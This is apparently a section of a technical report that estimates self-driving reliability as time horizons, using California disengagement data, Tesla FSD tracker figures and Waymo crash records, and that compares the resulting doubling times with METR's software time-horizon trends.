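Here xᵢ(t) is the distance that car i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the hazard rate, the number of disengagements per thousand miles for the company's fleet on that day. The hazard rate falls as the system improves. The researchers fitted three standard curves from software engineering and a more flexible one that can bend several times. They also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others, and found no sign that any were.

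Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 per thousand miles to 0.05 over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. By the end, both companies' cars drove about 20,000 miles between disengagements. Zoox's rate stayed at 0.6. Pony AI appeared to improve a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same data by month and were more cautious. They assumed that each company's rate changes by a constant percentage a month, and allowed for the fact that disengagements bunch together more than independent events would. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, and Pony AI's about three times as much. If β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, the distance between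 disengagements doubles every −ln 2 / β months. Their estimates imply these doubling times:

| Company | β per month (standard error) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 (0.016) | 33 months | 13 months to no growth |
| Cruise | −0.072 (0.012) | 10 months | 7 to 14 months |
| Pony AI | −0.146 (0.042) | 5 months | 3 to 11 months |
| Zoox | +0.008 (0.023) | none | 19 months to no growth |

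Even with 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, the data cannot show whether Waymo improved between December 2017 and November 2019. The 17-month doubling time depends on the exceptional figure for 2020, which came after the period both studies cover. Pan and colleagues also warn that disengagement counts exclude any dangerous behaviour that the safety driver does not act on.

### The rules since April 2026

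New regulations took effect on April 28, 2026 and replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. The last full year of the old series is therefore the one that ended in November 2025. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must file under each permit:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
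| Miles travelled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| System failures | monthly | – | quarterly |
| Immobilized vehicles | – | monthly | quarterly |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | – |

Companies must also report collisions under all three permits, and since July 2026 they must pass on any notice a police officer issues for a suspected traffic violation by one of their cars.

The hard-braking report has the most exact definition. In the DMV's February 2026 proposal, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Events count only where the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or more, which excludes many city streets. Sensors can measure these events without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary. But hard braking is sometimes the right response to another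 driver's mistake, so a hard-braking event is a poor definition of failure for a time horizon.

System failures look more like the old disengagements, but they are a much smaller category. The rule uses SAE's definition, which covers malfunctions that prevent the system from driving reliably. It probably does not cover a safety driver taking over because a working system has misjudged a gap. Khan and colleagues put hardware, software and similar system problems at 17% of the disengagements with a known cause in 2022 and 2023. In Waymo's 2017 report, hardware and software discrepancies made up 22 of the 63 disengagements. Miles per system failure could therefore be several times higher than miles per disengagement for the same car, and joining the two series would give the false appearance of a large improvement.

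For driverless cars, an analyst could compute a horizon by dividing miles travelled by the number of immobilized vehicles. This would add Waymo's commercial service to the data. A car that gets stuck has clearly failed to finish its drive, and there is no safety driver to end the drive early out of caution. But if a remote worker gives the car guidance and it moves on, the company may have no immobilization to report, so better remote support could lengthen the horizon without better software.

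A growth rate will take longer to measure. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles in a quarter and has 100 immobilizations, or one every 50,000 miles. Chance alone could move that figure by about 20% in either direction, while a horizon that doubles every 20 months rises by only 11% a quarter. It would take about a year of reports to distinguish growth from chance.

Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. By early December, companies should have filed one quarter of data on cars in service. The DMV's memo sets deadlines for filing but no date for publication. Experience with California's other robotaxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, is discouraging. The commission began requiring more detailed data on mileage and stopped vehicles in January 2025, but SFCTA found the first reports heavily redacted because companies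 had asked for confidentiality.

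## Converting miles between interventions into a time horizon

The tracker lists 395 miles per critical disengagement for build 13.2.9 and 1,950 miles for version 14. METR's method for converting distances into time horizons gives 50% horizons of about 6.8 hours and about 34 hours, respectively. At a 99% chance of success, the horizons are only 6 minutes and 29 minutes. The results depend most on which disengagements count as failures, which METR's description does not specify.

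### From miles to hours

METR starts with the mean distance between disengagements for each version of the software. It drops versions with few city miles or few highway miles, without stating a cutoff, and adjusts the means for the rest as if drivers had covered equal distances on both kinds of road. This stops a version from looking better just because its testers drove more on highways.

METR does not spell out the adjustment, but the arithmetic is simple. If a car averages c miles between disengagements in the city and w miles on highways, then one mile of each contains 1/c + 1/w disengagements on average. The balanced distance is therefore

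2 / (1/c + 1/w) miles per disengagement.

For a car that goes 700 miles between interventions in the city and 2,000 on the highway, the harmonic mean is about 1,040 miles. The ordinary average, 1,350 miles, would be too high because it gives the safer highway driving too much weight.

The mileage filter matters because each kind of road gets half the weight, no matter how few miles were driven on it. Suppose volunteers log 5,000 city miles with 25 disengagements, but only 100 highway miles. The balanced figure is 400 miles if they have no highway disengagements and 133 miles if they have one.

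At METR's assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, a drive with equal city and highway miles averages 40 miles an hour and spends two-thirds of its time in the city. At that average, 395 miles between failures takes 9.9 hours and 1,950 miles takes 48.8 hours. The two tracker figures cover whatever mix of roads the volunteers drove. The two existing estimates of the city share of miles, 62% and 42%, would give average speeds of 37 and 42 miles an hour, changing the hours by at most 8%.

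The assumed speeds matter little for growth, since they scale every version's horizon by the same factor. If city traffic averaged 20 miles an hour, every city horizon would be 50% longer and the doubling time would stay the same. The conversion does narrow the gap between city and highway driving. A car that goes 700 miles between failures in the city and 2,000 on the highway lasts 23 hours in the city and 33 on the highway.

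### From hours to a horizon

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is longer than the 50% horizon. To get from one to the other, METR assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that a car is as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first. Call the rate λ failures per hour, and let S(t) be the chance of driving for t hours without one. Over a short further time dt, a car that is still going fails with probability λ·dt, so S(t) shrinks by λ·S(t)·dt. The curve that shrinks in this way is

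S(t) = e^(−λt) = e^(−t/MTBF),

because the mean time to failure at a constant rate is 1/λ. Setting S(t) equal to the required chance of success p and solving for t gives the horizon:

t = MTBF × ln(1/p).

METR uses p = 0.5, which makes the multiplier ln 2, or 0.693. The car has only a 37% chance of lasting as long as its MTBF, because a few very long stretches pull the mean above the median. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, this exponential curve is the only one with a constant failure rate. The formula is therefore accurate only to the extent that the car's failure rate is constant.

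| Chance of success | Multiplier | Horizon at 395 miles | Horizon at 1,950 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 6.8 hours | 34 hours |
| 80% | 0.223 | 2.2 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1.0 hour | 5.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0101 | 6 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 36 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

Ord (2025) proposed the same formula for METR's software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this formula, the 99% horizon is always about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so horizons at all success probabilities double at the same pace. However, the choice of probability has a large effect on when a horizon reaches a given length. If the driving horizon doubles every 20 months, the 99% horizon takes about ten years to reach the 50% horizon's current length.

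In software, a 50% horizon is the easiest to measure and a 99% horizon is very hard to measure. METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. In driving, the 99% horizon is easier to measure than the 50% horizon, at least for critical disengagements. The volunteers' drives average about 18 miles, or 27 minutes at 40 miles an hour, and 98.9% of those on version 14.2 had no critical disengagement. The records are therefore a direct measure of how often the car succeeds at a half-hour task, although many of the drives repeat the same commute and are not the diverse sample METR calls for. The 50% horizon of 34 hours has to be extrapolated from drives about 1/75 as long, because nobody drives for 34 hours without a break.

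METR fitted no difficulty slope for driving. For benchmarks where it had only an overall score, it could not estimate both the horizon and the slope β, so it used the average slope from its software tasks. It considers the missing slope less of a problem for driving because the mean time between failures "is already a valid metric". The mean is valid without a slope, but a horizon at a given probability depends on how the chance of success falls with drive length, which the constant hazard rate determines. The resulting curve is steeper than the software slope implies. Doubling a drive's length from the 50% horizon cuts the chance of success to 25%, which triples the odds of failure, whereas the software slope multiplies them by 1.8.

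### All disengagements or only critical ones

METR's text refers only to the "mean distance between disengagements" and gives no figure for the resulting Tesla horizon. For version 12.3.6, Electrek reported 28 miles between disengagements of any kind, which gives a 50% horizon of 29 minutes, and 181 miles between critical disengagements, which gives 3.1 hours.

The ratio between the two counts also changes from build to build. For version 12.5.2, Electrek found 17 miles between disengagements and 35 between critical ones, in about 2,500 miles of driving. Those distances give horizons of 18 and 36 minutes. The horizon is about 40% shorter than for 12.3.6 when counting every disengagement, and about 80% shorter when counting only critical ones.

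For later versions, the share of drives with no disengagement gives a rough estimate of the distance between disengagements. If drives average 18 miles and the hazard rate is constant, this distance is −18 / ln(share). For version 12.3 this gives 32 miles, close to the 28 miles that Electrek reported for 12.3.6. The table applies the same estimate to the figures in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, the June 2026 analysis of the tracker, but omits version 14.1, which has too little data.

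| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | 50% horizon, critical only | Estimated miles per disengagement | 50% horizon, all disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 3.1 hours | 32 | 33 minutes |
| 12.5 | 273 | 4.7 hours | 60 | 1.0 hour |
| 13.2 | 444 | 7.7 hours | 82 | 1.4 hours |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 28 hours | 97 | 1.7 hours |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 30 hours | 41 | 43 minutes |

From version 12.3 to 14.3, the horizon grew tenfold when measured by critical disengagements, but by less than a third when measured by all disengagements. Some of the drop in the last row may come from better recording, since build 14.3.2 added structured logging of the reasons for a disengagement. But even from version 12.3 to 14.2, the all-disengagement horizon only tripled, while the critical one grew ninefold.

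METR published its study in July 2025, before version 14. From version 12.3 to 13.2 the two counts stayed about a factor of five apart, so the ambiguity greatly changes METR's horizon but probably has little effect on its growth rate. Anyone who extends the series to version 14 has to choose one count, and that choice largely determines whether the series shows any recent growth.

METR seems more likely to have based its figure on critical disengagements, because miles per critical disengagement is the tracker's headline statistic. METR's other remarks do not settle the question. It says computer use is the only field in its study with short horizons, but those were around a minute or two, so a Tesla horizon of either 1.4 or 7.7 hours would be long by comparison.

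It is also unclear which count better fits the idea of a time horizon. A software task fails if the result is wrong, even if the mistake is harmless, which is a reason to include the wrong turns and bad merges that the FSD Community Tracker labels non-critical. But a driver may take over out of courtesy to someone else on the road when the car would have reached its destination anyway. The number of drives that the car would have failed to complete properly is probably between the two counts.

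### When the failure rate varies

A constant hazard rate is a reasonable first guess for one car on one kind of road. The tracker combines data from many kinds of road, and its state averages range from 80 miles per critical disengagement in Oregon to 2,524 in Texas.

Suppose that a car spends half its driving time in conditions where it fails once an hour on average, and half in conditions where it fails once in 100 hours. Pooled together, that is 0.505 failures an hour, an MTBF of 1.98 hours and a 50% horizon of about 1.4 hours. But if each drive takes place entirely in one kind of conditions, and the two kinds are equally common, the chance of lasting t hours is

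S(t) = ½e^(−t) + ½e^(−t/100).

The share of all drives that have not failed falls to one half at about 3.4 hours, nearly two and a half times the pooled estimate. By then, 97% of the difficult drives have failed and 97% of the easy ones are still going.

Pooling would give the right horizon if every drive switched between the two conditions many times. When each drive has its own constant intervention rate, pooling always makes the horizon too short, because an average of exponential curves lies above the single exponential curve with the average rate. The size of the error depends on the chance of success used to define the horizon. In this example, the 99% horizon is 1.2 minutes by either method, because almost none of the difficult drives have needed an intervention by then. The true 25% horizon is 69 hours, but pooling gives 2.7 hours.

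The effect is a little smaller with the tracker's extremes, Oregon and Texas. If half of all drives had Oregon's failure rate and half had Texas's, pooling would give a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours, while the true median would be 5.1 hours.

Pooling can also hide progress. If the car in the first example became ten times more reliable in easy conditions, the pooled horizon would stay at about 1.4 hours, because nearly all its failures happen in hard conditions. The true median would rise from 3.4 to 5.3 hours.

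Some failures may depend more on the number of trips than on the hours driven. If half of all disengagements happened while the car was pulling out or parking, its horizon for one long drive would be nearly double what the formula gives. This is because a single 34-hour drive has only one start and one finish, while 34 hours of ordinary driving contain about 75 of each.

METR notes that people may use FSD only in conditions they know it can handle, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the car fails once in 50 hours on 90% of a driver's usual roads and once an hour on the other 10%, and the driver always takes the wheel on the hard roads. The measured 50% horizon is 35 hours. If the driver used the system everywhere, the MTBF would be 8.5 hours and the pooled horizon 5.9. If such drivers began to trust the system on harder roads as it improved, progress would also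 look slower than it is. METR considered this bias a smaller problem than its lack of Waymo data.

### What records of individual drives would allow

With records of each drive's length, roads and outcome, an analyst would not need to assume a constant disengagement rate. For each mile, the analyst could take the drives that got that far and find the share that completed the next mile without a disengagement. Multiplying these shares together gives a survival curve without assuming its shape. A drive that reaches its destination after ten miles counts for those ten miles and then leaves the sample, because we don't know what would have happened next. The curve might fall to 50% within the length of real drives if it counted all disengagements, but it would not if it counted only critical ones. In that case, the analyst would do better to report the 99% horizon, which needs no extrapolation.

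Even a perfect survival curve would not show why the failure rate changes. Suppose cars seem to fail less often in the second hour of a drive than in the first. Each car may become less likely to fail as a drive goes on, or the difficult drives may have ended by then, leaving the easier ones. Ord raised the possibility of this second effect in the software data, where some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves METR fits to software tasks cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and showed that repeated attempts at the same task can help.

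In driving, repeated attempts would be several trips over the same route. In the example with two kinds of conditions, 68% of one-hour drives succeed. If all routes were equally hard, two drives over the same route would both succeed 46% of the time (0.68 squared). If half the routes are easy and half are hard, both drives succeed 56% of the time, so a rate above 46% shows that routes differ in difficulty. If each route has a constant hazard rate, two-hour drives should also succeed 56% of the time, because one two-hour drive carries the same risk as two one-hour drives. A higher success rate would suggest that the hazard falls during a drive, and a lower rate would suggest that it rises.

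The test requires two trips over the same route to be independent apart from the route itself, but a storm or an impatient driver can affect both. It also requires long drives to be no easier per hour than short ones, but in practice long drives include more highway. An analyst would therefore have to compare drives on similar roads, by different drivers on different days.

No public source has records this detailed for enough driving. The California data that Hong and colleagues used gave only each car's monthly mileage. The researchers spread this mileage evenly over the days of the month, so they could not test how the risk changed during a drive. Tesla's unpublished data might be detailed enough, and according to Electrek, the data covered 4.5 billion miles of FSD driving by mid-2025.

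## Estimating how fast the driving horizon doubles

METR estimated in July 2025 that Tesla's driving horizon was doubling every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year). The estimate from data up to June 2026 is shorter, about 14 months, because version 14 was a large improvement. This later estimate uses only six data points, and its 95% interval runs from 8 months to about five years. Even a doubling time of 8 months would be slower than the growth of software horizons.

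### Fitting the line

The logarithm of a quantity that doubles at a steady pace rises in a straight line. To estimate the pace, an analyst fits

ln h = a + b·t,

where h is the horizon, t is the release date in years and b is the slope. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / b, so METR's 0.6 doublings a year corresponds to a slope of about 0.42. Converting miles to hours changes a but not b, so an analyst can fit the miles directly.

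METR kept only versions whose horizon was longer than every earlier version's, then fitted a linear spline, a line made of straight segments that can bend where they meet. For benchmarks, it measured the doubling time over the period in which the spline rises from the length of the shortest tasks to that of the longest. Driving has no fixed set of tasks, and METR does not give the dates its 20-month estimate covers.

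The choice of an exponential curve comes from METR's work on software, where an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. For driving, METR says only that the data are consistent with exponential or slightly faster growth. With so few versions, many other curves would fit too.

Keeping only record-setting versions makes growth look faster when the measurements are noisy, because lucky versions stay in the series and unlucky ones drop out. Suppose ten versions are equally good and volunteers record about 30 critical disengagements on each. The luckiest version will look about a third better than it is. If the true horizon doubled every 20 months for three years, overestimating the last record by that much would make the doubling time look like about 16 months.

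### Why METR's two figures differ

Before the full study came out, METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in *Cross-domain time horizon*, a post of preliminary results, that Tesla's self-driving had improved "only 6x in 3 years". Sixfold growth is 2.58 doublings, so the doubling time would be 36 months / 2.58, or about 14 months. With the full study's doubling time of 20 months, the horizon would have grown 3.5-fold in three years. Kwa warned that the preliminary data might have problems, but neither text explains why the driving figure changed.

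The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which months are compared. Roth, the analyst who extracted the tracker's data in June 2026, lists the share of drives without a critical disengagement for every month since February 2022. If the hazard rate is constant and the average drive stays the same length, the distance between critical disengagements is proportional to −1 / ln(share). From March 2022 to March 2025, the share rose from 75.2% to 95.9%, so the distance grew 6.8-fold, doubling every 13 months. From June 2022 to June 2025, the share rose from 86.1% to 94.9%, so the distance grew 2.9-fold, doubling every 24 months.

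Fitting a line through all the months, instead of comparing two of them, reduces the problem but does not remove it:

| Months included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| February 2022 to June 2025 | 20 months |
| July 2022 to June 2025 | 31 months |
| February 2022 to May 2026 | 16 months |
| July 2022 to May 2026 | 19 months |

The first row matches METR's result, but this is partly a coincidence, because the monthly shares mix old and new builds while METR used only record-setting versions. The table is more useful for showing how much the estimate depends on the starting date. Leaving out the first five months of the 41-month series lengthens the doubling time by half, because the reported failure rate fell by about two-thirds between February and June 2022.

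### Roth's fit and its dates

Roth also fitted a line to miles per critical disengagement and got a doubling time of 0.97 years, or 11.6 months. He used the build with the most data from each major version since version 10, plus a figure for version 14 as a whole. He gave the latest point a weight of 1 and halved the weight for each earlier point, so the latest point has 51% of the total weight and the latest two have 76%.

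The dates in his code are too early, in one case by more than a year and a half:

| Build | Miles per critical disengagement | Natural log of miles | Date in Roth's code | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | 4.85 | 2022.0 | May 25, 2022 (2022.40) |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 5.34 | 2022.5 | June 19, 2023 (2023.47) |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 5.34 | 2023.5 | February 17, 2025 (2025.13) |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 5.98 | 2024.5 | May 11, 2025 (2025.36) |
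| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 6.96 | 2025.9 | mid-February 2026 (2026.13) |
| Version 14 overall | 1,950 | 7.58 | 2026.2 | June 2026 (2026.46) |

The date for build 10.12.2 is when Tesla began sending it to employees and internal testers, according to Tesla North (2022). The dates for builds 11.4.4, 12.6.4 and 13.2.9 come from Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta 11.4.4 (2023.7.20) Official Tesla Release Notes* (2023), *Update 2024.45.32.20 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.8)* (2025) and *Update 2025.14.6 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.9)* (2025), respectively. Build 14.2.2.5 was reaching customers by February 16, 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.45.10 Release Notes* (2026).

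The last row has no single release date because it pools every version 14 build since October 2025. Roth labels the figure June 2026 but codes it as 2026.2, which is roughly March. Either date gives nearly the same result.

The slope of the best line through the points is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where y is the natural log of miles and a bar marks an average. With the actual dates and equal weights, the average date is 2024.83 and the average log is 6.01. The top of the fraction comes to 7.29 and the bottom to 12.47, so the slope is 0.585 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.585 = 1.19 years, or 14.2 months. Repeating the calculation with Roth's weights and dates gives:

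| | Roth's dates | Actual dates |
|---|---|---|
| Roth's weights | 11.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Equal weights | 14.2 months | 14.2 months |

Correcting the dates raises Roth's growth rate, because his last four points have 95% of the weight and span 16 months instead of the 32 in his code. With equal weights, the correction makes no difference, because the whole series still covers about four years.

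The correction also makes the trend much less smooth. Roth reports an R² of 0.93, meaning the line accounts for 93% of the variation, and says it comes from 93 builds. An equal-weight line through his six points gives exactly that value, so it probably describes those points instead. With the actual dates, R² falls to 0.76, and the values barely change from June 2023 to February 2025 before rising ninefold in 16 months.

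Fitting two quantities to six points leaves only four degrees of freedom for estimating the line's accuracy. The 95% interval for the equal-weight slope runs from 0.13 to 1.04 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time between 8 months and 5.2 years. METR's 20 months is well within that range. This interval is based on treating the points as independent, although the version 14 total includes the miles from build 14.2.2.5.

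### How much each choice matters

The fits below all use the actual dates and equal weights.

| Points included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All six | 14 months |
| All except the version 14 total | 18 months |
| Builds before version 14 | 30 months |
| Builds before version 14, without 12.6.4 | 22 months |
| Build 11.4.4 onwards | 11 months |
| Build 12.6.4 onwards | 5 months |

Including version 14 makes the largest difference, shortening the estimated doubling time from 30 months to 14 months. Electrek noted that version 14 arrived a year after Tesla's last significant update, so improvements reach customers in large, infrequent steps. A series that ends just after a step will show faster growth than one that ends just before it. METR published its estimate three months before version 14 began to reach customers.

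The combined figure for version 14 also makes recent growth look too fast. At 1,950 miles, it is higher than the figures for both version 14.2 (1,642) and version 14.3 (1,750) because it includes a small number of drives on version 14.1 that had unusually few interventions. Dating it four months after build 14.2.2.5 implies that reliability nearly doubled in that time, but much of the driving it covers happened earlier.

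A later start makes growth look faster for the six builds but slower in the monthly series. The monthly series begins with a rapid improvement in early 2022, which a later start leaves out. The six builds begin in May 2022, after most of that improvement, so a later start mainly leaves out the years of slower growth that followed.

Hardware explains part of those slow years. Build 12.6.4 was for Tesla's older HW3 computer, while 13.2.9 was for the newer HW4. Not a Tesla App lists both in the same May 2025 update, but the newer cars went 1.9 times as far between critical disengagements, almost a full doubling with no time between the builds. Different drivers may account for some of that, but a line from 12.6.4 to 13.2.9 mostly measures the change of computer. Leaving out the HW3 build shortens the doubling time before version 14 from 30 months to 22, close to METR's figure. With version 14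 included, leaving it out shortens the doubling time only from 14.2 months to 13.6.

METR's rule of keeping only records would not reliably remove the HW3 build, 12.6.4. All six points are records, but 12.6.4 beat 11.4.4 by less than two miles. If its figure had been 205 miles instead of 209, the rule would have dropped it, and the doubling time before version 14 would have been 22 months. The rule would also work poorly with version 14.1. If that version's figure of 9,263 miles passed the filter for low-mileage versions, no later version 14 figure would count as a record, and the doubling time would be about 10 months.

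The choice of which event to count affects the doubling time more than any of these. From version 12.3 to 14.2, critical disengagements became nine times rarer, while all disengagements together became three times rarer, so the doubling time is twice as long for all disengagements as for critical ones. If the series ends at version 14.3 instead, the doubling time for all disengagements is about nine times as long as for critical ones, because that version had many more non-critical disengagements.

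The type of road matters less. From version 12.3 to 14.3, the distance between critical disengagements grew tenfold on all roads and sevenfold in cities, which makes the doubling time about 17% longer in cities. A gradual shift towards city driving has an even smaller effect. If a car went 700 miles between failures in the city and 2,000 on the highway, the past year's shift in Motorhead's figures would lower its combined distance by 6%.

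Driving data are so sensitive to these choices because the horizon has not grown much. METR argued in January 2026 that its software growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude. For example, changing the 2019 horizon of OpenAI's GPT-2 from half a second to three seconds would lengthen the doubling time only from about six months to seven, given a horizon of one hour in March 2025. The same sixfold error in Tesla's starting point would be larger than all the growth between builds 10.12.2 and 13.2.9, which was 3.1-fold over three years.

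### Roth's projection for 2031

Roth used his line to estimate when Tesla's cars would be reliable enough to drive without supervision. His threshold was roughly 30,000 miles between disengagements, the level at which he says Waymo removed its safety drivers. He treated these as city miles and converted them to about 48,000 miles on all roads, which is 24.6 times the version 14 total, or 4.6 doublings. His line reaches 48,000 miles around 2031. He gives 2030 as the optimistic case and 2033 as the conservative one.

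The range is too narrow even if the threshold is right. With the actual dates, the line crosses 48,000 miles in 2030 with Roth's weights and in 2033 with equal weights. At METR's 20 months per doubling, Tesla would reach that distance in 2034. The 95% interval for the equal-weight slope gives crossing dates from 2029 to about 2060.

Roth calls his interval a prediction interval, but his formula measures only uncertainty about the position of the line and leaves out the scatter of individual versions around it. He also writes that the interval widens to a factor of about 100 by 2032, whereas his code gives a factor of about 17.

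The threshold is less well supported than the fit. It matches Waymo's 2020 figure in California's disengagement reports, which rests on 21 events. Waymo used simulation to choose those events, whereas drivers decide which disengagements count as critical in the FSD Community Tracker. If half of Tesla's critical disengagements were unnecessary by Waymo's standard, Tesla would be one doubling closer to the threshold than in Roth's comparison.

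Waymo also did not need its test cars to average 30,000 miles between disengagements in every area to keep operating without safety drivers. They averaged about 17,000 miles in 2023 and 19,000 in 2025, while Waymo's driverless service in California was growing. These averages come from the harder areas where Waymo was still testing, so 17,000 miles may not be enough for driverless operation.

The conversion from city miles to all roads makes the threshold too low. Roth divided 30,000 by a city share of 62.5%, which is correct only if cars never have a critical disengagement on a highway. Comparing city miles directly avoids the conversion. Version 14.3 averages 853 city miles between critical disengagements, so the gap to 30,000 is 35-fold instead of 24.6-fold, which adds about half a year at Roth's pace.

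Roth also projects a date for each state by applying the national growth rate to its current figure. Oregon, at 80 miles per critical disengagement, needs a 600-fold improvement, which would take about nine years at Roth's growth rate and 15 at METR's. Both estimates assume that difficult places improve as quickly as easy ones.

Tesla claims about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for version 15 in November 2026, which would pass Roth's threshold four years earlier than projected. Adding that point to the six others would shorten the equal-weight doubling time from 14 months to between 8 and 9 months. But Tesla has not published the data behind the claim.

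### Comparison with software

Small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth over a couple of years. A horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(24/T) in two years:

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla builds before version 14 | 30 months | 1.7-fold |
| METR's driving estimate | 20 months | 2.3-fold |
| Six Tesla points, equal weights | 14 months | 3-fold |
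| Roth's fit, as published | 12 months | 4-fold |
| Roth's fit, actual dates | 9 months | 6-fold |
| Software, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 11-fold |
| Software, November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

The software growth rate depends much less on the starting date. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was only about 20% faster than growth from 2019 to 2025, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to just under six months. Growth has since sped up further. In January 2026, METR estimated that software horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, while Kwa's more generous estimate for Tesla was sixfold in three years.

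The data support a large gap between the doubling times for driving and software, but they don't establish a precise ratio. Both software rates are outside the 95% interval for the six Tesla points, although the seven-month rate is only just outside it. For the period METR studied, the doubling time was 20 months for driving and four to seven months for software, a ratio of roughly three to five. For the period up to mid-2026, the doubling times were 14 months and 3.6 months, a ratio of about four, which falls to about two and a half with Roth's weights.

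The gap disappears only if one compares Tesla's fastest stretch with software's long-run average. From build 13.2.9 to the version 14 total, the distance between critical disengagements doubled about every six months, slightly faster than software horizons did from 2019 to 2025. But that rate comes from a single step between two versions, and the version 14 total is inflated. Software horizons have also recently doubled every 3.6 months, which is faster than even Tesla's fastest stretch.

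The likely errors in the Tesla data mostly make the driving horizon appear to double faster than it did. Drivers who come to trust the system wait longer before taking over, newer cars replace older ones in the sample, and the record-only rule favours versions that did well by chance. Drivers starting to use the system on harder roads has the opposite effect. If the true doubling time were 3.6 months, the horizon would have doubled 13 or 14 times between May 2022 and June 2026. To produce the measured doubling time of 14 months, the shift to harder roads would have to hide about 10 of those doublings, a 1,000-fold improvement, which is more than any plausible change in where people drive could hide.

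## Checking the result against driverless cars and crash records

Waymo's driverless cars went about 780,000 miles between police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 18,000 hours. Tesla's version 14 has a horizon of 34 hours when critical disengagements count as failures. For serious crashes, Tesla's own data give its supervised cars a horizon of 92,000 hours. These horizons are not very informative to compare directly because they are based on different kinds of failure. Growth rates are easier to compare. Waymo's airbag crashes suggest a doubling time of roughly 15 months, close to the estimates for Tesla.

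### The objection that Tesla is the wrong car

METR's software trend follows the best model at each date. A commenter on *Cross-domain time horizon*, Kwa's preliminary post, argued that a driving trend should do the same, and that Tesla was far from the best. Kwa replied that he would love to have Waymo data, but that it seemed to go back only to September 2024 and to cover crashes and injuries but not disengagements. He had seen claims that Waymo went 17,000 miles between disengagements, but did not believe them without a precise definition.

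That number matches the 2022 and 2023 averages for Waymo's test cars in California's disengagement reports, and would give a 50% horizon of about 390 hours at 30 miles an hour. Kwa was right to be wary of the number, because Waymo used simulations to decide which takeovers to report.

The objection is stronger against the length of METR's driving horizon than against its growth rate, because a company can be far ahead and still improve at the same pace as its rivals. Testing the growth rate requires a type of failure that Waymo has counted the same way for several years, and crashes are the best candidate.

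### Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The reduction is 82% both for crashes with any reported injury and for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

These percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Waymo puts the first reduction at 55 crashes, or 94.8%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a true average anywhere from 31 to 440 million miles per crash. The other two reductions are much more certain because they are based on more crashes, with about 183 injury crashes compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and 80 airbag crashes compared with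 437 expected.

Waymo gets its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies widely by location, with 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and just under 2 in Phoenix.

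The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, police across the US recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A two-car collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's count. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make Waymo look 1.8 times worse relative to human drivers than it is.

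One adjustment in Waymo's favour raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so its advantage over human drivers does not depend on this adjustment.

The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and it can't show how the cars would cope with snow because Waymo's cities get little of it. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo has beaten the average driver, which is easier than beating a sober and attentive one. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the crash list and mileage for others to check.

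### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 736 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, as well as incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash.

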